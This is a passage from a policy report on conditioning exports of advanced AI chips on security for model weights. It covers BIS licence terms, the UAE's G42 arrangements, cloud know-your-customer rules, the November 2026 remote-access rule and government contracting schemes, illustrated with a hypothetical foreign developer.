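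The main purpose of these conditions is to keep the chips away from the Chinese military and protect American supply. In a statement published by BIS, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the sales as a way to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The conditions are a reasonably practical way to control how many chips China gets and how powerful they are, but a weak way to make Chinese developers protect their model weights. There is little experience to judge them by, because the Chinese government has held its companies back from buying H200s.

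### What remains in December 2026

BIS's general export rules no longer contain a detailed security baseline for foreign data centres receiving chips. The China route still includes descriptions of physical security and customer screening. Under the November 2026 rule, a chip supplier must also get information about a foreign data centre's customer checks, mainly to find out whether it is serving Chinese companies. This requirement can stop prohibited customers from renting the chips, but it does not protect a data centre's legitimate users from theft.

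BIS can still write security conditions into individual licences. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. Older controls require licences for various other countries. The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement for companies that the US government has approved in advance. Conditions in individual licences may be stricter than any in the general rules, but other buyers cannot plan for them because they have not seen them.

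If chips need a licence in Tarn's country, BIS could require Tarn to meet the old security baseline and consent to on-site reviews before the next delivery. It could leave out the placement limits and the ban on training, so that Tarn would have something to gain by complying. In much of Europe, a data centre with ordinary customers can buy the same chips without a licence, so BIS has no approval to attach conditions to.

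The November rule does let BIS get round this, according to WilmerHale, by sending "is informed" letters that require a licence for supplying particular buyers or destinations. Anthropic received one of these letters in June. To stop Tarn's data centre from simply switching suppliers, BIS would have to write to every major American chip designer or amend the regulations. Amending the regulations would also let BIS publish the security conditions, which would give the data centre time to design its next hall to meet them.

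## Negotiating assurances with a foreign government

The US government can also set conditions by bargaining with one country at a time. It has done so with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose leading AI company, G42, has sought American chips since the Biden administration. G42 builds data centres and sells computing power through its cloud division, Core42. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's promises are nearly equivalent to promises from the state.

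### Microsoft's stake in G42

American officials distrusted G42 because of its Chinese partners. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that they feared China was using its relationship with the company to spy on the United States, according to Fortune (2023). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, soon told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides. G42 then removed its Huawei equipment and moved work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board.

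Alongside the investment, Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two private companies, which consulted both governments while drafting it. Microsoft says the agreement holds both companies to US standards or better on cyber and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and know-your-customer checks. Microsoft's account does not specify the measures or the penalty for a breach. TNW reports that the deal gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology.

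Microsoft is therefore both a supplier and an administrator. It has a reason to be strict, because it needs export licences for its own data centres in the UAE, and a reason to be lenient, because it owns part of G42. A merchant's bank is in a similar position under the payment card rules, though it doesn't usually own shares in the merchant.

### The regulated technology environment

G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls a regulated technology environment, which grew out of the agreement with Microsoft. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes the main controls:

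| Control | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Hardware from Western countries only | Hidden Chinese access |
| Servers physically separate from cameras and cooling systems | Attackers who get in through less secure equipment |
| Screening of staff, customers and visitors, and no Chinese nationals on the staff | Spies and prohibited users |
| Encryption to a US government standard | Anyone who intercepts the data |
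| Constant monitoring of computing use | A customer secretly training a very large model |

The first two controls are physical, and the last two work through software. G42 says the environment also follows the "principles" of NIST 800-53. That is a looser commitment than meeting FedRAMP High, which BIS's January 2025 baseline required.

G42's announcement also doesn't mention a limit like BIS's on how fast data can leave. The environment mainly addresses the American fear that China will get the chips or use them remotely. A developer that rented computing power from G42 would benefit from the guards and encryption, but would need to know more before trusting the site with its model weights.

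In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador to Washington, promised regular audits, outside validation and active oversight by both governments. He did not name the auditors or say whether anyone would publish their findings.

### From framework to chips

In March 2025 the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, which helped its case for more chips, according to Fortune (2025). During President Trump's visit in May, the two governments agreed on a framework for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promises that the first data centre will meet "robust US security standards" but doesn't specify them. It also provides for easier Emirati investment in the United States and a joint working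 group to monitor progress.

The chips came more slowly, and American companies got theirs first. In September 2025, Microsoft received licences to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. An A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100, so the licences covered roughly as much computing power as Tarn uses. In October, BIS approved exports for other American companies in the UAE, such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States in return.

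G42 was still waiting, although Semafor reported that its protocols already met industry standards and that it had little left to improve. Weak security was therefore probably not the reason for the delay. One analyst suggested that the Trump administration was too busy.

In November 2025, BIS approved chip exports to G42 equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. If each counts as one B300, that is equivalent to about 119,000 H100s, or six times Tarn's supply. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. It assigned BIS to monitor compliance. The ambassador announced the first deliveries of Nvidia chips in May 2026.

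### Tracking every token

In February 2026, G42 announced a plan to let American officials see how it was using the chips. It would build a "common operating picture", a continuous record of where the chips were, who controlled them and what they were authorised to do. It also intended to use cryptography to track work on its clusters down to individual tokens.

Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress that the plan was a pilot for "a potential model on a voluntary basis", Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. Helberg said it combined cryptographic tracking with end-user verification (checking who is really using the chips). He hoped it could spread to other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that co-operate on AI supply chains.

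The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* now describes the system as a working pilot that gives American partners a real-time view. No public evidence shows how well it works. Even with a perfect log of tokens, officials would still have to find out whether an approved customer was a front for somebody else, which is harder than logging tokens.

Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* objects that G42 owns the framework, so it can shape the standard to suit its own chip purchases. This is a fair criticism of a voluntary scheme. BIS could address this by writing the requirements itself and having someone other than G42 verify the records.

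### Which terms are public

| Arrangement | What the public knows | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance agreement, April 2024 | The subjects it covers | Microsoft, through audits |
| Regulated technology environment | The general types of control | Unnamed outside auditors and both governments |
| Framework, May 2025 | The size of the campus and the promise of investment | A joint working group |
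| Chip approval, November 2025 | The maximum number of chips | BIS |
| Tracking plan, February 2026 | What G42 intends to record | G42 runs the system and American officials view the results |
| BIS rule, July 2026 | The full text | BIS, which keeps an export control officer in the UAE |

Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed plan of a data centre's defences would help an attacker. But BIS published a security baseline in January 2025, so it could publish the general requirements for G42 too. Without published requirements, other companies cannot copy what G42 did, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken its promises.

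### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which includes close American partners such as South Korea and many European states. It also took the UAE off two lists of countries of concern, one for missiles and one for chemical and biological weapons. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), the UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which countries co-ordinate their export rules.

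BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips sent to the UAE but exempted particular recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them:

| Recipient | Licence-free chips |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes, with no end date |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes, with no end date |
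| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No, but BIS intends to review licence applications favourably |
| Everyone else | Only if BIS approves them |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. Exporters still need a licence for certain prohibited uses and users, according to Mondaq.

G42 and Core42 have 270 days to become "U.S. companies". If they do not, they must apply for renewed approval or lose the exemption. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, each of which could block an applicant under the 2024 data centre programme, have no formal role in the decision. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new arrangement left no room for debate within the administration.

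When BIS considers an application, it looks at the company's compliance record and at American national security and foreign policy interests. But it included no security measures in G42's current exemption, so the chips arrive without the conditions that a licence could include. The earlier agreements may still bind G42. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, said at the Aspen Security Forum that the company would keep the controls it had designed, and he called the idea that it would relax them "inaccurate", The National reported.

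BIS also set no limit on how many chips G42 could buy before April. The preliminary 2025 deal reportedly gave 100,000 chips a year to G42. At that rate, about 74,000 would arrive in 270 days, and BIS could not recall them if it later refused to renew the approval.

### A model or a reward?

The best argument for the arrangement is that G42 changed its behaviour to get chips. It gave up Huawei equipment, accepted an American company as an auditor and offered American officials a view of its clusters. A general rule might not have achieved as much, because few companies would do this without a large reward. Helberg said that the US government had done "very thorough due diligence" and that the UAE had taken verifiable steps to address American concerns, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026).

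Critics doubt that G42 changed as much as it says. The Senate Democrats cite press reports that US intelligence had caught the company providing technology that China used to improve its missiles, and that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm instead of giving them up. Their report is partisan and relies heavily on journalists' anonymous sources. Helberg answered that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties, but that is also hard for outsiders to verify.

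The other main criticism concerns why the UAE got its new status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) credits the UAE with preventing the misuse of American technology, but also with supporting Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. It also notes that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in the United States.

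Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, points to money more closely tied to the president. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, just before Trump returned to office. MGX later used the firm's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Helberg denied any impropriety, arguing that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of wrongdoing.

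The arrangement is a poor model for a security standard even if every payment was innocent. Military and investment ties can be good reasons to trust a government, because it has more to lose by cheating, but they don't show that a data centre is hard to steal from. If a company can win approval through its government's investments, it has less reason to spend money on guards and encryption. Military ties may also add to the danger. Iran has threatened OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi, and checks on customers would not protect the site from a missile attack.

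### What is a "US company"?

BIS did not define the term, and export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a requirement. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. It could also put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies or setting up a new American entity. G42 has not announced a decision.

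American ownership could solve the problem that makes conditional access necessary. A US court can give orders to an American parent company, so BIS would no longer depend entirely on G42's wish for more chips. But American ownership would not make the buildings in Abu Dhabi more secure, and the Emirati government could still send police to seize the servers.

The UAE has an obvious reason to object to American ownership of G42, a national champion: its government would have to give up control of the company to keep a supply of chips that it has already made large concessions to get. American ownership would also hurt G42's business of selling governments a service that is supposed to keep their data under their own laws wherever the servers are. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American companies may have to hand over customers' data in criminal cases even when they store it abroad. Andrew Leber,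 a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the main selling point of G42's sovereign data centres.

That may be too strong. Core42 already runs a "sovereign" cloud on Microsoft's Azure services for more than 47 Abu Dhabi government entities, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes sovereign AI as regulated sectors accelerate adoption* (2026). Those customers evidently accept some dependence on an American company, but they might feel differently if one also owned Core42 and controlled its staff and encryption keys.

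The experts EnterpriseAM consulted disagreed about what the Trump administration wants. The deadline may let the administration reconsider if chips reach China. It could also give American negotiators something to trade for investment, or lead to the US government taking a stake in G42, as it did in the chip maker Intel. The UAE also has some leverage as a large investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

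By early December 2026, with four months left, neither side had publicly settled the question. The UAE signed another American security initiative on 15 November. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to work together to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The published summary commits them to that shared aim but includes no security baseline or inspections.

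### Saudi Arabia's Humain

In November 2025, Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received approval for the same number of chips as G42, under the same unpublished "rigorous" requirements. Saudi Arabia has kept warmer ties with Chinese firms, including a deal for Lenovo to make servers in the kingdom, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. So a first approval did not require cutting off Chinese companies as thoroughly as G42 says it did.

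BIS began treating the two companies differently in July, when it exempted G42 but gave Humain nothing similar. Humain's deal is worse commercially but may be better for security, because BIS can still add requirements whenever Humain needs another licence.

### An agreement with Tarn's government

Tarn's government, unlike Tarn itself, could offer BIS permission for foreign inspectors to enter the country and do their work. It could also promise not to seize the model weights, or at least to warn BIS before its police searched the data centre. An agreement on those two points would fill the largest gap in a contract with Tarn alone.

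BIS should not negotiate over the security baseline. If Tarn's government could win approval by pledging $1 billion of investment it had already planned, Tarn might never hire the security team it needs. BIS could publish the baseline, name Tarn and its data centre as approved recipients, and renew the approval each year if Tarn passes an outside audit. Trade and defence officials could still negotiate about everything else, but concessions such as a new air base would not make up for a failed audit.

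Tarn might also wait a long time for a deal. G42 had Microsoft's backing, a $1.4 trillion pledge and a chairman who could approach the White House directly, and it still spent much of 2025 waiting for a licence. A small country without these advantages could easily wait longer, so BIS should let Tarn qualify under a general rule while the governments negotiate.

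## Using data centres and cloud companies as gatekeepers

The operator of Tarn's data centre knows how many chips Tarn uses and who pays for them, and can switch them off. Researchers have argued since 2023 that governments should make such operators check their customers. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that in practice makes many data centres outside the United States do so. However, the checks are meant to find Chinese customers, so a developer with no Chinese connections can pass them with very poor security.

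### Know your customer

Banks have to check who their customers are, which makes it harder for criminals to use false names. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to check who was renting their advanced chips, and a Chinese company could rent chips that US export rules stopped it from buying.

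The duty would apply when a customer's work requires more than a set total number of operations. Cloud companies can estimate a customer's total from their bills, because they charge by the chip-hour. If Tarn used all 20,000 of its chips for 90 days to train a model, it would pay for 43.2 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the training run would take at most about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The real number would be lower, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

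Above the threshold, the cloud company would confirm customers' identities, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile written by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training methods improved. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies because they thought it would cost American cloud companies business and push China towards its own chips or other suppliers. A cloud company that kept a Chinese customer could at least see how much computing power the customer was using, and could cut off access at any time.

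The scheme is mainly a way to find out who is building powerful models, but Egan and Heim also considered security. They pointed out that the voluntary security promises leading American developers made in 2023 would be effective only if the companies providing the computing power kept them too. They also cited Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, who wanted the United States to restrict sales of the best American chips to buyers that accepted minimum standards.

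Each of the four roles that Heim and colleagues gave cloud companies in 2024 has a limit when the aim is to protect Tarn's weights:

| Role | What Tarn's data centre would do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guard the building and the machines | It does not control Tarn's offices |
| Record keeper | Log how much computing power Tarn uses | The log shows quantities, not intentions |
| Verifier | Check who Tarn is and what kind of work it is doing | It cannot read Tarn's code |
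| Enforcer | Restrict or end access if Tarn breaks the rules | It loses Tarn's rent |

### What a data centre can see

Heim and colleagues think providers could work out what kind of job a customer is running, and how much computing power it has used, mostly from information they already hold. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, while activity on a service open to the public rises and falls with its users' waking hours. But a provider cannot currently tell what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data.

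Most of the weaknesses that make weights easy to steal are just as hard for a data centre operator to see. The operator of Tarn's data centre could count the bytes leaving Tarn's servers, which would help it enforce an output limit. But it could not tell how many of Tarn's engineers have permission to copy the weights, or whether one of them has a copy at home.

Confidential computing may eventually help. It lets a chip keep a customer's data hidden even from the company that owns the machine. Heim and colleagues hope that, after more research, customers will be able to use it to prove facts about their work without revealing the work. It would also protect Tarn's weights from a dishonest technician at the data centre.

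Some data centres see even less, because they only house servers that their tenants own. In an advisory published by Mondaq (2026) before the November rule, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned these hosts that they could still be liable under US export rules if a tenant or subtenant had restricted chips in the building. It advised them to find out who owned the chips, who had access to them and why.

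### Two attempts that stalled

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making customer checks compulsory. Its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. For each corporate customer, they would also have had to identify anyone who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25%, according to National Law Review. Cloud companies would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had similar duties.

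The industry objected. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained of "fatal flaws" and warned of harm to people around the world who value their data privacy. Several trade associations argued in a letter published by CCIA (2024) that the identity checks would do little for national security. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF supported the aim but predicted that the measures would be ineffective.

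The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that called for the reports on AI training. The identity checks came from an earlier order that Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could probably revive them without Congress.

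Congress was working on the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences when foreigners use controlled chips over a network. BIS had advised since 2009 that a company renting out computing power was not exporting anything. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a 2014 opinion that the same was true of programs people use online without downloading them. The House passed one version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The House passed a second version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

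The bill sets no threshold, so BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses needed a licence. The Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its own rule in November, and the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a milder bill from June, under which cloud companies could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

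### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS went ahead without either bill. Under its new rule, anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or 23 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

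Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. For Nvidia's newer B300, the limit is about 222 chips. Tarn's 20,000 H100s are 26 times the limit, but Tarn is not based in a listed country, so the rule does not normally restrict the data centre's service to it.

TPP measures how much computing power a customer has at any moment, whereas Egan and Heim would count how much it uses in total. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s for a year without triggering the rule. But it would get only as much computing power as Tarn uses in 14 days, so this gap is fairly small.

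#### Linked data centres

BIS adds together the computing power at linked data centres, sites that share work and data as a single system. A Chinese AI company that rented 500 H100s in one city and 300 in another would exceed the limit if the two sites were linked.

Law firms describe the sum differently. WilmerHale describes one total for all the listed-country companies a data centre serves, while Katten advises data centres to keep a separate count for each group of related customers. A data centre with several small Chinese customers could be over the limit by WilmerHale's count but under it by Katten's.

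#### Customers acting for somebody else

The rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country if the customer trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or provides the company with models. If Tarn licensed its model to a Chinese bank, for example, some or all of Tarn's 20,000 chips might count towards the limit. The data centre would then have to get a licence or persuade Tarn to drop the bank as a customer.

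#### Suppliers that would rather not know

It is risky for a chip supplier to try to avoid the rule by asking no questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. The supplier must also obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

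Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) therefore calls customer checks "effectively mandatory" for data centres. A data centre that keeps no records will find it hard to buy chips, so BIS has not had to send inspectors to thousands of buildings.

The recipient's customers can change after the chips arrive, so a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient in writing that serving listed-country customers above the limit will first require BIS's permission.

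#### Existing services and newly licensed countries

Data centres that were already above the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift, which makes it hard for a data centre to know what it would be violating.

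The one exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. The supplier has to report the customer to BIS. The exemption is uncertain because Katten found a passage in BIS's explanation suggesting that data centres serving these systems also need a licence after 90 days.

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil addresses the same problem. According to National Law Review, the four Asian countries became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after BIS tightened its controls on China, because data centres there could rent the chips to Chinese companies. Suppliers that use the exemption for American-owned recipients must report to BIS every month. BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

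The rule covers chips that go abroad, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States.

### Identity and security

A data centre that follows the rule perfectly will know a lot about who its customers are and nothing about how well they guard their models. Here is how the November rule would treat four customers, compared with a security baseline for every large developer:

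| Customer | November rule | Security baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn, with poor security | No licence needed | No access until it improves |
| Tarn, with good security | No licence needed | Access |
| A Chinese developer with 10,000 H100s and good security | Licence needed | Meets the baseline, but still needs the licence |
| A Chinese developer with 500 H100s and poor security | No licence needed if it is the only such customer | Probably too small for the baseline to apply |

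Tarn has no reason to spend more on security under the November rule, because it gets the same chips regardless. A Chinese developer has little reason to do so either. Better security might help its application, but BIS has not published a security standard that would qualify it for a licence.

This is a weakness even if BIS cares only about China. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models. If Chinese spies stole Tarn's weights, they would have a model trained on 20,000 of those chips without renting any. They would also need few chips to run it. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Tarn's one terabyte of weights would fit on two ordinary servers with eight H100s each.

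### A clause that adds a security baseline

BIS already uses licences to control how a buyer deals with its own customers, so covering security would take only a few more sentences in a licence. Its January 2026 rule on chips for China requires the buyer to have "rigorous" checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. Katten now advises data centres to put audit, suspension and termination rights in their contracts so that they can act if a customer resells computing power to a listed country, and the same rights would work for security.

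BIS could add this clause to the licence for the next chips going to Tarn's data centre:

> If an AI developer uses more than 80 million TPP in total, here and elsewhere, the operator may rent chips to it only while it holds a valid security certificate. The certificate must confirm that the developer meets the BIS security baseline at every site where it keeps model weights. If the certificate lapses, the operator must stop the developer's training runs within 24 hours and inform BIS. The operator must put these terms in its contract with the developer.

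The clause applies to developers from any country. Its threshold is equivalent to about 5,050 H100s, much higher than the limit in the November rule, because good security has a large fixed cost. A security team of the minimum size for SL3 would cost $9.6 million a year at the salaries assumed for Tarn. At $2 per chip per hour, that is 72% of the annual rent on 758 H100s, 11% of the rent on 5,050, and less than 3% for Tarn.

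The words "here and elsewhere" stop Tarn from dividing its work among five data centres with 4,000 chips each. No single data centre operator could see that Tarn was doing this, so Tarn would have to declare its total, and BIS would have to compare the figures from different suppliers. Egan and Heim expected the same problem with their threshold. They wanted cloud companies to cooperate to prevent evasion, and asked the government to explain how the companies could share information without breaking competition law.

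The certificate has to cover every site because a copy of the weights takes up so little space. Otherwise Tarn could train its model in a well-guarded data centre and leave a copy in a badly guarded one. The outside body that administers the standard would issue the certificate.

The clause would bind only data centres that need a licence. To cover others, BIS would have to amend its regulations to make the baseline a condition of supply. Suppliers could then include it in the written warning they already have to send with unlicensed chips.

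### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS's authority is weakest over what a foreign data centre does with chips it already has. Senator Dave McCormick, who supports tighter controls and introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, said of remote access that BIS "has no authority to require a license".

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were illegal before November. Since October 2023, it has required a licence for chips sent abroad "for" a Chinese company. BIS now says this requirement always covered chips sent to a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. It encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable". Companies that relied on the earlier guidance will probably feel that BIS changed the rules afterwards.

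A security clause would be easier to defend in court if BIS put it in a licence for new chips than if BIS imposed it on chips that Tarn's data centre had bought years ago without conditions. Deciding whether to allow an export is BIS's ordinary job, and the data centre could refuse the terms and go without the new chips.

Congress may settle part of the question soon. A revised AI Overwatch Act would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them over a network, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still has to pass the package. Even if it does, a ban on Chinese users would not necessarily give BIS authority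 to set security standards for Tarn.

Disagreement inside the government adds to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. Data centre operators deciding whether to spend money on compliance may wonder how long the rule will last.

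### Customer privacy

The privacy objection was stronger against the 2024 proposal, which covered foreign customers of every size. A small foreign business that rented one server would have had to hand over identity information to guard against somebody else training a dangerous model. A threshold of thousands of chips exempts almost all customers. Cloud companies already know how much computing power the customers above that threshold use, so Egan and Heim argue that counting it requires no loss of privacy.

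Checking ownership is more intrusive, and a security audit is much more so. An auditor may need to see Tarn's network plans, staff records and access logs, which would be very useful to a thief. Tarn would be right to object if all of this went to its data centre, or from there to BIS. The certificate limits the problem, because the data centre only needs to check whether it is valid. BIS would need more detail only if the auditor found a breach.

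Foreign governments may also object. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight duties could make it harder for American cloud companies to sell abroad, especially to public bodies. A ministry that uses Tarn's data centre might not want its name on a list that an American chip supplier can request. The data centre could leave small customers and those that do not train models out of its security reports, but it would still need to screen those customers for the November rule.

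### Gatekeepers that compete with their customers

Many of the largest cloud companies also make AI models or have close ties to companies that do. Google, for example, develops Gemini and rents computing power to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues also point to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. If Tarn rented its chips from one of these companies, that company would be its gatekeeper and might profit from Tarn's failure.

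A competitor could interpret an unclear rule strictly for Tarn and generously for its own partner. It could also tell from Tarn's bills when a new model was coming. An investor would be tempted to be lenient, because suspending a developer would reduce the value of its shares. A company that trains models in its own data centres has no outside supplier to check it. Heim and colleagues say such companies should not escape the rules by calling their computing power internal.

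American and British competition authorities were examining ties between cloud companies and AI developers in 2024. Heim and colleagues expected oversight duties to have little effect on competition, because the duties would affect only the few companies that run very large computing jobs. However, those companies are also the cloud customers most likely to compete with their supplier.

Gatekeeping can be awkward when a cloud company also competes with the developer it supplies. In June, the government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning of research by Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells its own AI models. There is no evidence that Amazon acted to hurt a competitor, and a company that finds a security problem should be able to report it. But customers would trust such reports more if an independent body checked them before the government acted.

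Data centre companies that don't develop models can be unreliable gatekeepers too, and a know-your-customer rule is of little use if the company doing the checks helps customers evade them. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

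BIS can reduce these conflicts by giving gatekeepers as little discretion as possible. A cloud company should look up Tarn's certificate, allow training while the certificate is valid, and stop the training if the certificate lapses. It should not see the audit report or decide whether Tarn's security is good enough. BIS should require the same certificate from cloud companies that train their own models, and check whether each company acts as quickly against its partners as against its competitors.

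Tarn's local data centre makes no models, so it has no reason to treat Tarn unfairly. But it does have an incentive to keep collecting $29 million a month in rent after the certificate has lapsed. To detect this, BIS could require the data centre to send the administrator its usage records for any suspended customer. The administrator could then compare them with the building's electricity use. Training on 20,000 chips takes roughly 30 megawatts, which is hard to hide from the electricity company.

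## Using government contracts, data and facilities

A government can set security terms for AI developers without regulating them, because they may want its contracts, its data, or the use of its land or computers. The US government has set such terms for its contractors for decades, but mostly to protect its own information, so a developer could protect an agency's files well and still keep its own model weights on a poorly secured server.

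Three American schemes show how these terms work:

| Scheme | Who certifies | How duties reach subcontractors | Foreign subcontractors | What failure can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified work | A Pentagon agency, for most departments | A cleared company may share secrets only with another cleared company | Their own government clears them | The clearance and the work that needs it |
| Sensitive defence contracts | The company, an accredited assessor or the Pentagon | The contractor repeats the clause in its subcontracts | Same clause, no exemption | The contract, and possibly damages |
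| Federal cloud services | FedRAMP, usually after an outside assessment | The cloud company answers for the services it relies on | No separate route | Certification and federal customers |

### Clearance for classified work

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) covers contractors that handle classified information. To be cleared, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it and show that the work requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, then examines the company's owners and senior managers, and the company must appoint someone to run its security. The rules get stricter from Confidential to Secret to Top Secret, as the damage a leak could do increases.

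Only companies organised under American law can get this clearance. If foreign shareholders could influence the company, the agency can require a board of cleared American directors to keep those shareholders away from classified work.

Before passing classified work to a subcontractor, a company must confirm that the subcontractor has clearance too. American inspectors have no authority over a subcontractor in Britain, so the two governments rely on a security agreement. Britain clears and inspects British companies under its own law and vouches for them to the Pentagon.

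The inspectors in this arrangement are local officials with legal powers, which deals with the hardest part of Tarn's case. The arrangement works because a partner government that inspects carelessly may stop receiving American secrets. Tarn's government has no comparable reason to protect Tarn's weights, unless BIS makes the country's chip supply depend on protecting them.

A contractor that neglects its security can lose its clearance, temporarily or for good. If all its work is classified, that could put it out of business. But Mitch and colleagues report that many firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the NISP and the Pentagon's cyber security rules a serious barrier to entry, partly because they have no security staff.

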